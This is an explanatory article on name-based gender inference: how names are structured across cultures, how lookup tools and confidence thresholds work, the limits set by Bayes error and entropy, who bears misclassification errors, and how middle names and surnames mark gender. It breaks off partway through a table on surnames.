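# Inferring gender from personal names: which parts of a name carry the signal, and who is harmed by relying on it

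## Names, gender and the tools that connect them

Name-based gender inference assigns a gender to a person from their name alone, or from their name and country. Researchers use it to count women among authors and inventors whose records have no gender field, marketing firms to sort customers, and auditors to check whether a lender treats men and women alike. It can work because most societies give boys and girls different names, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, an overview of how language-technology researchers use names. But there are many exceptions, because conventions differ between countries, a name can shift from one gender to the other over a few decades, and some parents deliberately choose a name that suits either.

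### The parts of a name

A full name in English usually runs given name, middle name, surname. The given name is chosen for the individual, and the surname is inherited or adopted at marriage. English speakers also call these two the "first name" and the "last name", but these terms can mislead when a name comes from elsewhere. W3C, the organisation that sets standards for the web, has collected examples for people who design forms and databases. In Mao Ze Dong, the surname, Mao, comes first, as surnames do in Japan, Korea and Hungary. The Vietnamese name Nguyễn Tấn Dũng also starts with the surname, but its bearer is addressed by his given name, as Mr Dũng, even on formal occasions. In V. S. Achuthanandan, a name from Kerala in southern India, the initials stand for a family name and the father's name, and the given name comes last.

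Some people have no surname. The second part of Björk Guðmundsdóttir's name is a patronymic, formed from her father's name. It means "daughter of Guðmundur", and his own patronymic, Gunnarsson, means "son of Gunnar". In parts of southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia, many people have only a given name. Forms that require a surname then collect entries such as "." or "Mr.", which W3C mentions as a known source of garbage data.

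"Middle name" is the loosest of the three terms. For an American it is often a second given name. The middle element of a Russian name is a patronymic, and that of a Chinese name may be a generational name (Mao Zedong shared Ze with his brothers and sister). A Filipino's middle initial usually stands for the mother's surname before marriage, so the J in Maria J. Go is for Jimenez. These differ greatly in their bearing on gender. Parents chose the American middle name for a particular child, probably with the child's sex in mind, whereas Jimenez comes from Maria's mother's family and would be the same for a brother.

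Other parts of a name can signal gender too. Boris Nikolayevich Yeltsin was married to Naina Iosifovna Yeltsina, whose patronymic and surname both end in the feminine *-a*. Sometimes the signal depends on reading two words together. W3C's Spanish example is a woman named María José Carreño Quiñones, and anyone who looked up José alone would take her for a man.

Romanisation, writing a name in Latin letters, removes further information. Four Japanese surnames with different characters (庄司, 庄子, 東海林 and 小路) can all become Shōji. The same happens to given names, and Gautam and colleagues note that many Chinese names have no gender association left once romanised.

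### How a lookup works

The simplest tool is a table of names. Its maker starts with a reference list, meaning a large set of people whose given names and genders are both on record, and counts how many women ($F$) and how many men ($M$) bear each name. The estimated probability that a bearer is a woman is then

$$p = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

and the tool returns "female" if $p$ is above one half and "male" if it is below.

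Amperity's *Gender prediction*, the documentation for customer-data software, describes a file built from about 130 years of baby names in US Social Security records. The file lists 156,111 girls and 7,710 boys called Lindsey, so $p$ is 156,111 / 163,821, or about 0.953, and every Lindsey gets the label "female". For someone who knows only the name, this rule makes the fewest mistakes, but all of them fall on the 7,710 boys.

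Users can decline to guess when a name's gender split is too even. The cut-off they choose is called the confidence threshold. Amperity keeps only names with a ratio above 20 to 1, or a probability above about 95%, since a ratio of $r$ to 1 equals a probability of $r/(r+1)$. A ratio of 100 to 1 gives 99%. Wais (2016), in *Gender Prediction Methods Based on First Names with genderizeR*, describes the thresholds in two well-known studies of academic publishing. One required a name to be ten times as frequent for one gender (0.91), and the other required a probability of at least 95%. A name that falls short of the threshold gets no label, which Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, call a non-classification. They distinguish this from a misclassification, where the label is wrong. A stricter threshold generally reduces misclassifications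 but leaves more people without a label.

Users also need to know how many records a probability is based on. When Wais queried Genderize, a widely used online lookup service, it classified the name Olesia as female with probability 1.00, based on four social-network profiles. Genderize's current documentation shows Peter as male with probability 1.0, based on 1,346,866 records. The result for Olesia is much less reliable, so users often set a minimum count as well (Amperity's is 1,000 boys or 1,000 girls).

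When the probability is close to one half, the label is little better than a random guess, and a small change in the underlying records can reverse it. *Chapter 6 API*, from an online textbook on collecting data from web services, runs the name Sasha through Genderize. In one version of the chapter the result is male, with probability 0.51 from 13,219 records; in another it is female, with probability 0.52 from 14,512. The add-on used in the chapter returns only the word "male" or "female" unless the user asks for more, which the chapter calls a dangerous default.

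Adding a country changes which rows the tool counts. Agify's *Name-to-Gender Classification*, from the provider of Genderize, gives the example of Kim, which is female with probability 0.70 across the whole database and male with probability 0.96 among people in Denmark.

All of this assumes that the tool has found the given name, which the word-order problem described earlier can prevent. If a customer's record has no separate given-name field, Amperity's sample code takes the first word of the full name. For Nguyễn Tấn Dũng, that word is the surname. Amperity restricts the file to audiences in the United States, which reduces the problem, though many people there have names that begin with the surname. Wais's software tries every word. Given "Pascual-Leone Pascual, Ana Ma", it looks up *ana*, *leone*, *ma* and *pascual* and keeps the most credible match. Agify looks up the whole string,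 then the part that seems to be the given name, then repeats both steps in Latin letters, so Δημήτρης Φωτόπουλος is looked up as Dimitris if the earlier steps fail. Because Agify always bases the lookup on the given name, it doesn't use the *-a* of Yeltsina, which is as good a cue as any in that name.

### Who uses these tools

Research on gender gaps is the best-documented use of gender inference, because patents and journal articles list names but almost never gender. The UK Intellectual Property Office, in *Female participation in inventorship* (2026), estimates how many inventors are women by inferring each inventor's sex from the given name. It relies on a dictionary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. WIPO's *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary* explains that the first edition, of 2016, merged 14 sources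 into 319,785 name-territory pairs covering 182 countries and territories. WIPO then used official languages to extend the coverage, reasoning that a name's gender seldom differs between countries that share a language. Pairing names with territories matters for names such as Andrea, which WIPO says typically belongs to women in the United States and to men in Italy.

Marketers use the guessed gender to choose what a customer sees. Klaviyo, whose software sends promotional email for online shops, uses a customer's first name and census data to label them "likely male", "likely female" or "uncertain". It advises shops to include something for both genders in any message they target this way.

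Customer databases can use first names to fill in forms. CAS's *First names and form of addresses*, a help page for a German customer database, describes a text file with lines such as "Diana;w", "John;m" and "Sam;m|w", where *w* stands for *weiblich*, female. If a clerk types John and selects France, the software fills in "male", "Monsieur" and, for letters, "Cher Monsieur". If the name is ambiguous, such as Sam, it leaves the gender and form of address blank, according to CAS's *Automatic functions for addresses*, and the clerk can overwrite any of the suggestions.

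Auditors also infer gender from names to check for discrimination. To find out whether a lender turns down more women than men, an auditor has to know which applicants are women, but outside mortgages US lenders usually don't record applicants' sex. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) is a law firm's audit of an online lending platform that scores applicants by machine learning. The auditors estimated each applicant's sex from the first name, using Social Security tables and an 80% cutoff, so that they could compare approval and interest rates for the two groups.

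### Three meanings of gender

The "gender" that a name lookup returns could mean self-reported gender, legal sex or perceived gender. Self-reported gender is what a person states when asked. Legal sex is the category in official records. In many countries a person can change it, and it is not always one of two; German civil status, for example, includes "diverse" alongside male and female. Perceived gender is what somebody else takes the person to be from a photograph, a voice or a name. The three coincide for most people, so it is easy to write "gender" without specifying which one is meant.

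A person's self-reported gender, their legal sex and the gender others assume from their name can differ in ordinary cases. If an Italian man called Andrea applies for a job in Germany, where Gautam and colleagues note that parents give that name to girls, a lookup restricted to Germany returns "female". This is wrong about his self-reported gender and legal sex, but probably right about what a German recruiter will assume, since the table reflects the same local convention the recruiter relies on. If a trans woman uses a new name everywhere except on her identity papers, that name matches her self-reported gender better than her legal sex. If she has not changed her name, it matches her legal sex better. A table with only two labels has no correct label for a non-binary person.

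Reference lists differ in which of the three they record. Birth registers record the sex that officials entered for a newborn, and parents usually choose the name with that sex in mind. The social-network profiles behind the early Genderize database contain the gender users reported for themselves, although Wais warns that any single profile may be fake. Researchers often test tools on another kind of list. Santamaría and Mihaljević assembled theirs from earlier studies in which people had searched the web for each author and looked for titles, pronouns or photographs. A pronoun on a university page may well come from the author, but a judgement from a photograph is perceived gender. Gautam and colleagues object that studies treat such labels as the truth about identity, when they would be a suitable standard only for perceived gender.

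Some producers of these labels now choose their terms more carefully. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (2022) uses "female" and "male" only for the groups its own classification scheme constructs. The UK Intellectual Property Office now writes "sex" instead of "gender" in its reports, following government guidance. The new word makes the claim clearer, but each label is still based on a given name. Gautam and colleagues go further, repeating the sociologist Weitman's (1981) advice to treat a name as evidence about the kind of people who gave it and not to draw conclusions from it about the person who bears it.

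### Two routes to harm

A wrong guess can misgender someone. If a German shop's database fills in "Frau" for an Italian man named Andrea, he gets a letter addressed to a woman, which may merely irritate him. For a trans person, the same mistake can repeat, in writing, a denial of who they are, and Gautam and colleagues count damage to dignity and psychological harm among the results. When the wrong label goes into a statistic, the person is counted in the wrong group. Leaving out everyone the tool cannot label does not solve this, because they are not a random sample. If they mostly have romanised Chinese names, for example, the study will underrepresent people with such names.

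Inferring gender correctly can also cause harm. An employer who prefers men can use a name to identify and reject a woman, and so can software that has learned the same preference from past decisions. According to Relman Colfax (2021), US credit law bars lenders, with limited exceptions, from using sex or any close proxy for it as a variable in a scoring model. First names would be an obvious candidate for such a proxy. The danger is worse for other traits that names can reveal. Gautam and colleagues point to persecuted ethnic and religious groups, whose safety is at risk when someone classifies them by name in order to target them.

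The two routes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. A more accurate tool misgenders fewer people, but it also works better for anyone who wants to treat women differently. Asking people directly, as W3C suggests for forms that demand "Mr" or "Ms" only to learn a person's gender, removes the guess but leaves a gender field in the database that is more reliable than any name. Amperity tells its customers not to use the prediction for pronouns or one-to-one personalisation because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. This advice is sensible, but it addresses only wrong guesses.

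A recruiter who mistakes Andrea for a woman and sets his application aside for that reason both misgenders him and discriminates by gender, because discrimination depends on perceived gender, whether or not the perception is correct. The same name lookup can also help detect discrimination or cause it. Upstart's auditors used the Social Security table to look for unequal treatment of women, but the table could have produced that treatment if it had been an input to the lending model.

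## How much a name can reveal in principle

A better tool would avoid the mistakes in name-based gender inference that come from a table with too little data or a misread name, but other mistakes would remain even with a perfect table because men and women share names. Two quantities help distinguish these kinds of mistakes. Entropy measures how uncertain a person's gender remains once you know their name, and the Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the information it has.

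### The limit for a single name

US birth records for 2018 list 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys called Avery, according to Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, a study of name classification by researchers at Yahoo. The share of girls, $p$, is 8,053 / 10,151, or 79%. Someone who knows only the name does best by guessing "girl" every time, and is wrong for the other 21%. That is the Bayes error rate for Avery:

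$$e = \min(p,\ 1-p)$$

A better algorithm can't lower this error rate, because it receives the same input for all 10,151 children. If it labeled a random tenth of them boys, it would get about 210 boys right and about 805 girls wrong. If it labels them all girls, every error falls on a boy, as with Lindsey.

Entropy puts the uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a person's gender remains once their name is known. It is zero if only one gender uses the name and one bit if both are equally likely, as in a fair coin toss. For Avery it is about 0.74 bits. Newborns as a whole split almost evenly, which is about 1 bit, so knowing the name removes only a quarter of the uncertainty, even though guessing the more common gender is right four times in five. Entropy falls slowly as a name becomes more one-sided. A name that is 90% female still has 0.47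 bits, and one that is 99% female has 0.08.

### The limit depends on the population

The 21% figure is for babies born in the United States in 2018. The same records since 1880 include 125,747 girls and 54,330 boys named Avery, so the lowest possible error over the whole period is 30% and the entropy is 0.88 bits.

Leslie is a more extreme case. Blevins and Mullen (2015), in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, describe software for historians that looks up a name among people born in a chosen range of years. Among American babies named Leslie, 92% were boys in 1900, 52% were girls in 1950, and about 96% were girls in 2000. The lowest possible error is therefore 8% for those born in 1900, 48% for 1950 and about 4% for 2000. A tool built on recent births would label every Leslie female, and would be wrong about 92% of those born in 1900. Knowing roughly when the person was born would avoid almost all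 of that error.

Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, give another figure for Leslie, a predicted error of 42%. They pooled 36 public sources that span more than 150 countries and more than a century. Each of these figures for Leslie is correct for its own population, so the choice between them should depend on whether the reference population resembles the people under study.

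A tool can appear to beat the limit when the people it classifies differ from the population used to calculate that limit. In the pooled data, Jean is among the names most evenly shared between men and women, yet every tool that Van Buskirk and colleagues tested matched the recorded gender of about 90% of the Jeans in one set of academic authors. Most of those Jeans were French, and in France Jean is a man's name.

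### What a surname adds

Most surnames are equally common among men and women, so on their own they reveal nothing about gender. They can still help when combined with a given name, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose a database contains 200 people called Andrea. Half are Italian, of whom 95% are men, and half are German, of whom 95% are women. That makes 100 men and 100 women, so the given name alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about gender, and the best guess is wrong half the time. If the surname reveals the country, as Rossi or Müller might, the uncertainty drops to about 0.29 bits and the error rate to 5%. Rossi alone is not evidence of gender, since about half of all Rossis are women, but it indicates which country's convention to apply to "Andrea".

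The general rule uses mutual information, written $I$, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. It gives an exact meaning to "gender signal". With $G$ for gender:

$$I(G;\ \text{given},\ \text{surname}) = I(G;\ \text{given}) + I(G;\ \text{surname} \mid \text{given})$$

The signal in the full name equals the signal in the given name plus what the surname adds for someone who already knows the given name. For the invented Andreas, the given name contributes 0 and the surname adds about 0.71.

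The second term is an average over all given names, so it can be misleadingly small. If one person in a hundred is called Andrea and every other given name reveals gender with certainty, surnames add only 0.007 bits on average. A researcher could truthfully report that surnames contribute almost nothing, even though they supply nearly all the information about gender in the full names of people called Andrea.

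Real names show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues trained one model on given names and another on full names, then tested both on 133 famous people called Andrea, 74 women and 59 men. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The given-name model scored 0.509 and the full-name model 0.823. Among Yahoo users generally, adding the surname raised accuracy by about ten percentage points for the given names split most evenly between men and women, and by much less for the rest. The full-name model still misclassified Andrea Fioroni, a female Argentine field hockey player, as a man. Her surname is Italian, but a surname can reflect where a family came from generations ago, while parents may follow the naming customs of the country where they live now.

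Two parts of a name can also carry some of the same information about gender. In Naina Yeltsina, the surname's feminine ending is a strong signal by itself, but it adds little for a reader who already recognises Naina as a woman's name. Adding the two signals together would count the shared information twice. How much a surname contributes therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

Extra information can also reduce uncertainty without changing any label. For example, if 80% of people with a given name are female, and their surnames divide them into two equal groups, one 95% female and the other 65% female, average entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits. But "female" is still the best guess in both groups, so the overall error stays at 20%. Using the surname only makes it clearer which labels are more likely to be correct, which helps a user who discards labels below a confidence threshold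 but not one who labels everybody.

### A taxonomy of names

Van Buskirk and colleagues use entropy to sort names into classes. They first set aside names absent from their reference data. They treat a name as strongly gendered if its entropy is at most 0.47 bits, meaning at least 90% of its bearers have the same gender. They then separate the names with at least ten records from those with fewer.

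Names with more than 0.47 bits of entropy are classified by how much entropy would remain, on average, for someone who knew the bearer's country, and separately for someone who knew the decade. If either figure is below 0.47, the name is conditionally gendered, like Andrea. If both stay above it, the name is weakly gendered.

Leslie falls in the weakly gendered class, despite being one-sided in both 1900 and 2000, because it was mixed in the years between. The American figures above give an entropy of 0.40 bits for 1900, almost 1 for 1950 and 0.24 for 2000. The plain average of the three is 0.55, which is above the cutoff.

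They then applied the taxonomy and their own classifier to three sets of people: 5,778 academic authors that Santamaría and Mihaljević had assembled, 10,464 researchers in language technology, and 7,188 US academics who stated their own gender in a survey. The last column of the table gives the share of the classifier's labels that matched the recorded gender.

| Class of name | Examples | Academic authors | Language-technology researchers | US academics | Labels that matched |
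|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly gendered, 10 or more records | Anita, Jose, Fatima | 76.2% | 83.2% | 88.0% | about 99% |
| Strongly gendered, fewer than 10 records | | about 4% | about 3% | about 2% | about 93% |
| Conditionally gendered | Andrea, Toru, Alexis | 9.1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 78–85% |
| Weakly gendered | Akira, Leslie, Kim | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% | about 70% |
| No data | | about 3% | about 3% | about 1% | no label |

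Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class of name, weighted by the class's share of the sample. The rounded figures in the table imply that about 95% of the labels for the academic authors are correct, close to the 95.4% that Van Buskirk and colleagues measured. They also imply that roughly four-fifths of the mistakes fall on the 17% of authors whose names are weakly or conditionally gendered. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk of mislabelling someone called Kim, and it would change if the sample contained more people with that name.

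### Are the tools near the ceiling?

Van Buskirk and colleagues conclude that existing tools already perform close to the Bayes error rate, so better algorithms can't achieve much more. They compared their classifier with four commercial services on the academic authors. All five scored between 93.8% and 95.4%, and they did well and badly on the same classes of names. They also grouped the authors by how strongly their names leaned toward one gender in the reference data. In each group, every tool did about as well as the data predicted.

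They then tested whether their classifier could be improved. It weights each source by its reliability, but a simple average of the 36 sources gave the same label for more than 99% of people. Adding a country guessed from the full name did not consistently help. For names with no data, they tried NamSor, the commercial service that labels the most names, and it did about as well as guessing "male" every time.

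The table supports them on overall accuracy. Suppose a researcher knew each person's true country and decade of birth, and this information settled the gender of every conditionally gendered name. Among the academic authors, the match for those names would rise from 85% to 100%. Since people with those names make up 9.1% of the sample, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. For the US academics, it would rise by about 1.1 points. These overall gains are very small, but the change would matter a great deal to people named Andrea.

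But the argument assumes that a name's written form is fixed. The classifier works on names in Latin letters without accents, which for Chinese names discards most of what a reader would use. Du and Zhang (2024), in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*, give the example of 妍, "beautiful", which is common in women's names, and 炎, "flame", which is common in men's. Both become "yan" in Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin. The methods page of a visualisation project, *About Not My Gender*, gives a measure of the loss. The project's makers gave 2,603 characters a gender score based on their use in names, then averaged the scores of characters that share a syllable. These averages explained only 24% of the variation among the characters. The lowest possible error for a Chinese name is therefore much higher in Pinyin than in characters, and researchers who can obtain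 the characters can get below the Pinyin limit.

Du and Zhang call the ceiling argument "somewhat one-sided" because it rests mainly on English and other languages written in Latin letters. Van Buskirk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. In their set of academic authors, 47% of people with apparently Chinese names fell into the no-data or weakly gendered classes, against 5% of those with apparently English names, and they knew of no method that overcame the loss. Whether the tools extract all the gender information left in Pinyin remains in dispute. Du and Zhang trained a model on names in both Chinese characters and Pinyin, then had it predict from Pinyin alone. It beat commercial services by 10% to 20% in relative terms, so those services had not reached the limit for Pinyin.

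Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared Genderize's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from a name alone. They used records of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, which show how many men and women have each Pinyin given name, and drew 10,000 names, deliberately including many that both genders use. Always choosing a name's majority gender would be right for 79.7% of bearers, averaged over the names, and no tool that uses only the name can do better. On the names that Genderize labelled, the highest possible accuracy was 79.0%, and Genderize reached 64.8%.

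The shortfall was small for the most evenly shared names, where even a perfect tool would be right only 55% of the time. It was large for names with a majority above 80%, where Genderize was right for 76.3% of bearers against a possible 92.7%. A better table of Chinese names would fix these errors. The gap shrinks when common names count for more, as they would in most real samples. Weighted by number of bearers, Genderize reached 74.1% against a ceiling of 80.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, came within one point of its ceiling on the same weighting, but it labelled only 28% of the names. In a check covering 4.5 million scientists, *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) also found much worse performance on romanised East Asian names than on Western ones.

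The conclusion about names with no data is also less secure than it looks, because the spelling of an unfamiliar name can strongly indicate gender. Hu and colleagues trained models on the letters of names from Yahoo accounts and tested them on names from US birth records that were missing from the training list. The best model was right for 94% of people with those names. This doesn't refute the NamSor result, because names in US birth records are an easier test than names missing from a worldwide collection of more than 500,000.

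Finally, the measured accuracy depends on which labels are treated as correct. Annotators labelled the language-technology researchers mostly by hand, using personal knowledge, photographs and lists of names. Where they relied on a name list, a tool built from similar lists would give the same label even if it was wrong. The survey of US academics avoids that problem, but Van Buskirk and colleagues excluded the fewer than 1% of respondents who chose "Other identity" or "Prefer not to say". Two labels cannot fit non-binary people, so a ceiling calculated without these people is slightly too high.

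### Who bears the errors of the majority rule

When a tool has no information about a name, it can maximise its accuracy by always guessing the larger group. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that labelling every name without data "male" matched the recorded gender in up to 77.5% of cases. In two of their three samples, this was slightly more accurate than NamSor, but the differences were not statistically significant.

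The guess labels everyone male, so its error rate is 0% for men and 100% for women. The overall error rate equals the smaller group's share. The majority of people called Avery are female, so the same rule mislabels every boy with that name.

Other rules distribute the errors differently. Take 1,000 people whose names reveal nothing, 775 of them men and 225 women, and compare three ways of guessing:

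| Rule | Expected accuracy | Men mislabelled | Women mislabelled | Estimated share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "male" | 77.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess "male" at random 77.5% of the time | 65.1% | 22.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle rule gets the share of women right because it mislabels about 174 people in each direction, so the errors cancel. It still misgenders a far larger proportion of women than of men. The coin has the same error rate for both groups but more than doubles the apparent share of women. Van Buskirk and colleagues point out that a tool generally can't have both equal error rates and equal numbers of errors unless the two groups are the same size or it makes no mistakes. A team that picks its tool by accuracy alone will choose the first row, the only one that labels no one as a woman.

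Leaving these people unlabelled can skew the sample instead. Among the language-technology researchers, 85% of the men had strongly gendered names with enough records, compared with 78% of the women, so keeping only those names would remove a larger share of the women than of the men. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026), a comparison of three commercial services, also found that confidence thresholds disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries.

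## Which parts of a name mark gender in different naming systems

Most inference tools look up the given name and ignore the rest. This loses little information for English names. But in Vietnam the middle name is a better indicator of gender than the given name, in Russia the surname alone is often sufficient, and a Sikh's given name may not indicate gender at all.

### Given names: meaning, form and convention

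*The sound of gender* (Ackermann and Zimmer, 2021) describes three ways given names mark gender. Some names mark it by meaning. The Turkish man's name Yılmaz comes from a word for "fearless", and the woman's name Gül means "rose". Chinese and Japanese names also work largely this way. Other names mark gender by form. In Italian, most names ending in *-a* are women's and most ending in *-o* are men's, though Luca is a man's name. Others mark it only by convention, so a learner of German has to memorize that Doris is a woman's name and Boris a man's.

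English relies mainly on convention, but the spelling still helps. In US birth records, Hu and colleagues found that 34.7% of women and 1% of men have a given name ending in "a". If the sexes are equally numerous, the probability that someone with such a name is a woman is

$$\frac{0.347}{0.347+0.010}\approx 0.97$$

A final "a" is strong evidence that a person is a woman, but nearly two-thirds of women have names that end differently. A person whose name doesn't end in "a" still has about a 40% chance of being a woman. On average, checking for a final "a" removes only about 0.17 of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about gender.

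The last two letters of a name can indicate gender better than the last letter alone. Names ending in "ua" are 98.1% male, because of Joshua, so a rule that treats names ending in "a" as female would misclassify nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues found that 78.7% of people in the records have a name whose last two letters go with one gender at least 70% of the time. This is why their letter-based models did well on unfamiliar American names.

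The endings that indicate gender differ between languages. Malmasi and Dras (2014), in *A Data-driven Approach to Studying Given Names*, trained classifiers on short letter sequences from lists of names in Latin letters. For German, the best indicators of a man's name included the endings *-o*, *-f* and *-us* (Ingo, Rudolf, Klaus), and those of a woman's name included *-a*, *-e* and *-ud* (Gisela, Brigitte, Gertrud). Classifiers using three-letter sequences were right for about 90% of German and Japanese names, 81% of Arabic names and 78% of Iranian names. A single model for all the groups, including a US list, was right for 81%. These percentages count each distinct name once, so a rare name counts as much as a common one.

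### Are some sounds masculine everywhere?

Ackermann and Zimmer tested whether such patterns hold across languages. They took the 30 most popular names for each sex in 13 countries, transcribed them with help from native speakers, and scored each sound for sonority, roughly how open and resonant it is. An open vowel such as "a" scores 10, and a consonant such as "t" scores near the bottom of the scale.

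In Poland, the median score for the final sound was 10 for women's names and 4 for men's, and in Germany it was 10 and 5. In Japan the medians were 9.5 and 9, and in China both were 5. A soft ending therefore can't be inherently feminine. One explanation for the German pattern is that speakers formed women's names from men's for centuries by adding *-a* or *-e*, as in Martina from Martin, and came to associate the ending with women.

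With the final sound left out, though, men's names in every country they compared had more vowels like "a", "o" and "u", which people tend to associate with large size, and fewer like "i" and "e". Pitcher, Mesoudi and McElligott (2013), in *Sex-Biased Sound Symbolism in English-Language First Names*, found the same tendency in popular British, Australian and American names, where Thomas is an example of a "larger"-sounding name. Ackermann and Zimmer think the stereotype of men as bigger may explain it.

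The evidence on consonants is less consistent. Slepian and Galinsky (2016) studied 270 million names as well as data from the US and India, and they link men's names with voiced sounds, which are made with vibrating vocal cords. But *Sex-biased sound symbolism in French first names* (2019) found that the unvoiced "s" and "sh" sounds in a name's last stressed syllable, as in Fabrice and Michel, indicate a man.

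The vowel pattern is interesting as linguistics but of little use for guessing a stranger's gender, because the difference is only 0.2 to 0.6 of a vowel per name. Most sound cues hold only within particular languages or regions. Even when Ackermann and Zimmer combined the vowel pattern with the other sound cues, their model classified 71% of names correctly in a sample from eight very different countries, and 81% in eight European countries with related languages.

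### Names that change gender

The gender associated with a name can also change within one country, as with Leslie. FlowingData's *The Most Gender-Switched Names in US History* (2019) counted 2,987 names, about 3% of the 95,137 in the data, whose majority gender switched between 1930 and 2018. They include some very common names, such as Ashley, which was given to more than 50,000 babies in its peak year.

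More names have moved from boys to girls than the reverse. Barry and Harper (1993), in *Feminization of Unisex Names from 1960 to 1990*, identified 33 names that Pennsylvania parents had given to at least 20 boys and 20 girls in 1960 and 1990 combined. Nine went from a male to a female majority, among them Taylor, Morgan and Casey, and only Jan went the other way. Misa (2024), in *Women's Participation in Computing*, also found a "net female shift" across US names between 1900 and 2000.

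Researchers disagree about why parents stop giving shared names to boys. Harvard Magazine's *The Half-life of Robin and Kim* reports that the sociologist Stanley Lieberson compared these names to neighbourhoods that tip into segregation, because parents avoid a name for boys once enough girls have it. In Illinois in 1995, 8% of the daughters of college-educated parents had one of 45 common androgynous names, against 3% of the sons. *Names and "Doing Gender"* (Pilcher, 2017) attributes the change to the lower value people place on femininity.

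*The stability of androgynous names* (2021) disputes this account. In US data from 1880 to 2016, most androgynous names rose and fell in popularity for both sexes together, and they stayed in use longer than other names. On this view, Leslie and Ashley became girls' names because parents came to like girls' names that end in a long "e" sound.

Barry and Harper's own counts fit this account well. Of the 15 shared names that were rare in 1960, 13 had become more popular for both sexes by 1990. The 14 that lost popularity lost it for both sexes. A name can thus become mostly female even while more boys are given it than before, because the number of girls given it grows faster.

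A name's gender balance among adults lags behind its balance among babies. Misa found that people named Leslie who wrote computing articles were mostly men in the 1970s, about evenly split around 2005 and mostly women by 2020. Among American babies named Leslie, the even split came around 1950. Part of the delay is the time it takes to grow up and publish, and part is presumably that computing has had more men than women.

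Rare names can appear to switch gender more than once. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) calls a name male or female in a given year if at least 85% of that year's bearers have that gender. By this rule, Victory was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. Few parents choose Victory, so a handful of births may account for each change.

Shared names are also becoming more common in the United States. *The 2024 baby name statistics are available* (2025) quotes the sociologist Philip Cohen as saying that about 75% of babies receive a name that is at least 99% male or 99% female, down from about 82% fifty years ago. Most of the decline is in all-boy names. Semafor's *Americans are increasingly giving babies androgynous names* (2022) cites Cohen's finding that more than one in 20 children born in 2021 had a name for which each sex made up at least 20% of bearers, against barely 1.5%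 in 1971. Such names have at least 0.72 bits of entropy. If the trend continues, inferring gender from American given names will get harder even if the tools improve.

### Middle names

In Vietnamese names, the traditional middle name Thị strongly suggests a woman, and Văn a man. *Gender Prediction Based on Vietnamese Names with Machine Learning Techniques* (To, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a collection of 26,850 full names of university students, Thị was widespread among the women, and Văn and Minh were the most common middle names among the men.

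Vietnamese given names often mark gender less clearly. Anh is common for both sexes, but someone named Tuấn Anh is more likely to be a man and someone named Tú Anh a woman. In experiments by To and colleagues, the middle name alone predicted gender better than the given name alone.

Parents don't have to use Thị or Văn, and Ngọc and Thanh are common middle names for both sexes. A word's position in the name also matters. One woman in the data has the middle name Tú and the given name Văn, and the models classified her as a man, probably because Văn is so common as a man's middle name.

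Many databases outside Vietnam have fields only for a given name and a surname. If a clerk enters Nguyễn Thị Hiền as "Hien Nguyen", the record omits Thị, the word that identified her as a woman, and a better lookup table for Hien wouldn't restore it.

Evidence on English middle names is much thinner, partly because the UK's Office for National Statistics leaves them out of its published baby names to protect people's identity. Bush, Powell-Smith and Freeman (2018), in *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice*, worked instead from volunteers' transcriptions of local birth registers, covering about 22 million people born in England and Wales between 1838 and 2014. They labelled a name male or female if more than 95% of its bearers in US records had that gender:

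| | Female | Male | Unisex or unknown | Share unisex or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct first names | 1,656 | 1,221 | 367 | 11% |
| Distinct middle names | 820 | 849 | 1,977 | 54% |

More than half of the middle names therefore have no clear gender. Many are probably surnames, since English families have often used the mother's maiden name as a child's middle name.

But a typical middle name reveals more than the table suggests. The table counts Elizabeth and an obscure family surname once each, although far more people are called Elizabeth. The registers also didn't record sex, so Bush and colleagues had to assign genders based on American first names, which left any surname that Americans don't use as a first name as "unknown". A reasonable reading is that a second given name such as James is about as informative as it would be in first place, while a family surname reveals almost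 nothing.

Even a clearly gendered middle name matters mainly when the given name is ambiguous, as with Leslie James.

Word order matters in Spanish double names, since María José is a woman's name and José María is a man's. A tool that uses only the first word gets both right, while one that looks up each word separately finds the same two words in both. First names with more than one word are common in user records. In the Yahoo data that Hu and colleagues studied, about 34% of the distinct entries in the first-name field contained a space, as in Ana Carolina.

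### Surnames and patronymics

English, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese surnames indicate almost nothing about gender by themselves because sons and daughters inherit the same form. To and colleagues found that the most common surnames were the same for male and female students, and they cite research showing that about 40% of Vietnamese people are called Nguyễn. *Gendec* (Pham and Nguyen, 2023) says that Japanese surnames don't separate men from women because they are inherited.

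In other systems the form depends on who bears the name. Many Russian surnames began as possessive adjectives (Ivanov meant roughly "Ivan's"), and Russian adjectives agree with the gender of the person they describe. The same thing happens in several related languages, while Greek, Lithuanian, Icelandic and Sikh names mark gender in their own ways:

| Naming system | Man | Woman | Forms that don't separate the sexes |
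|---|---|---|---|
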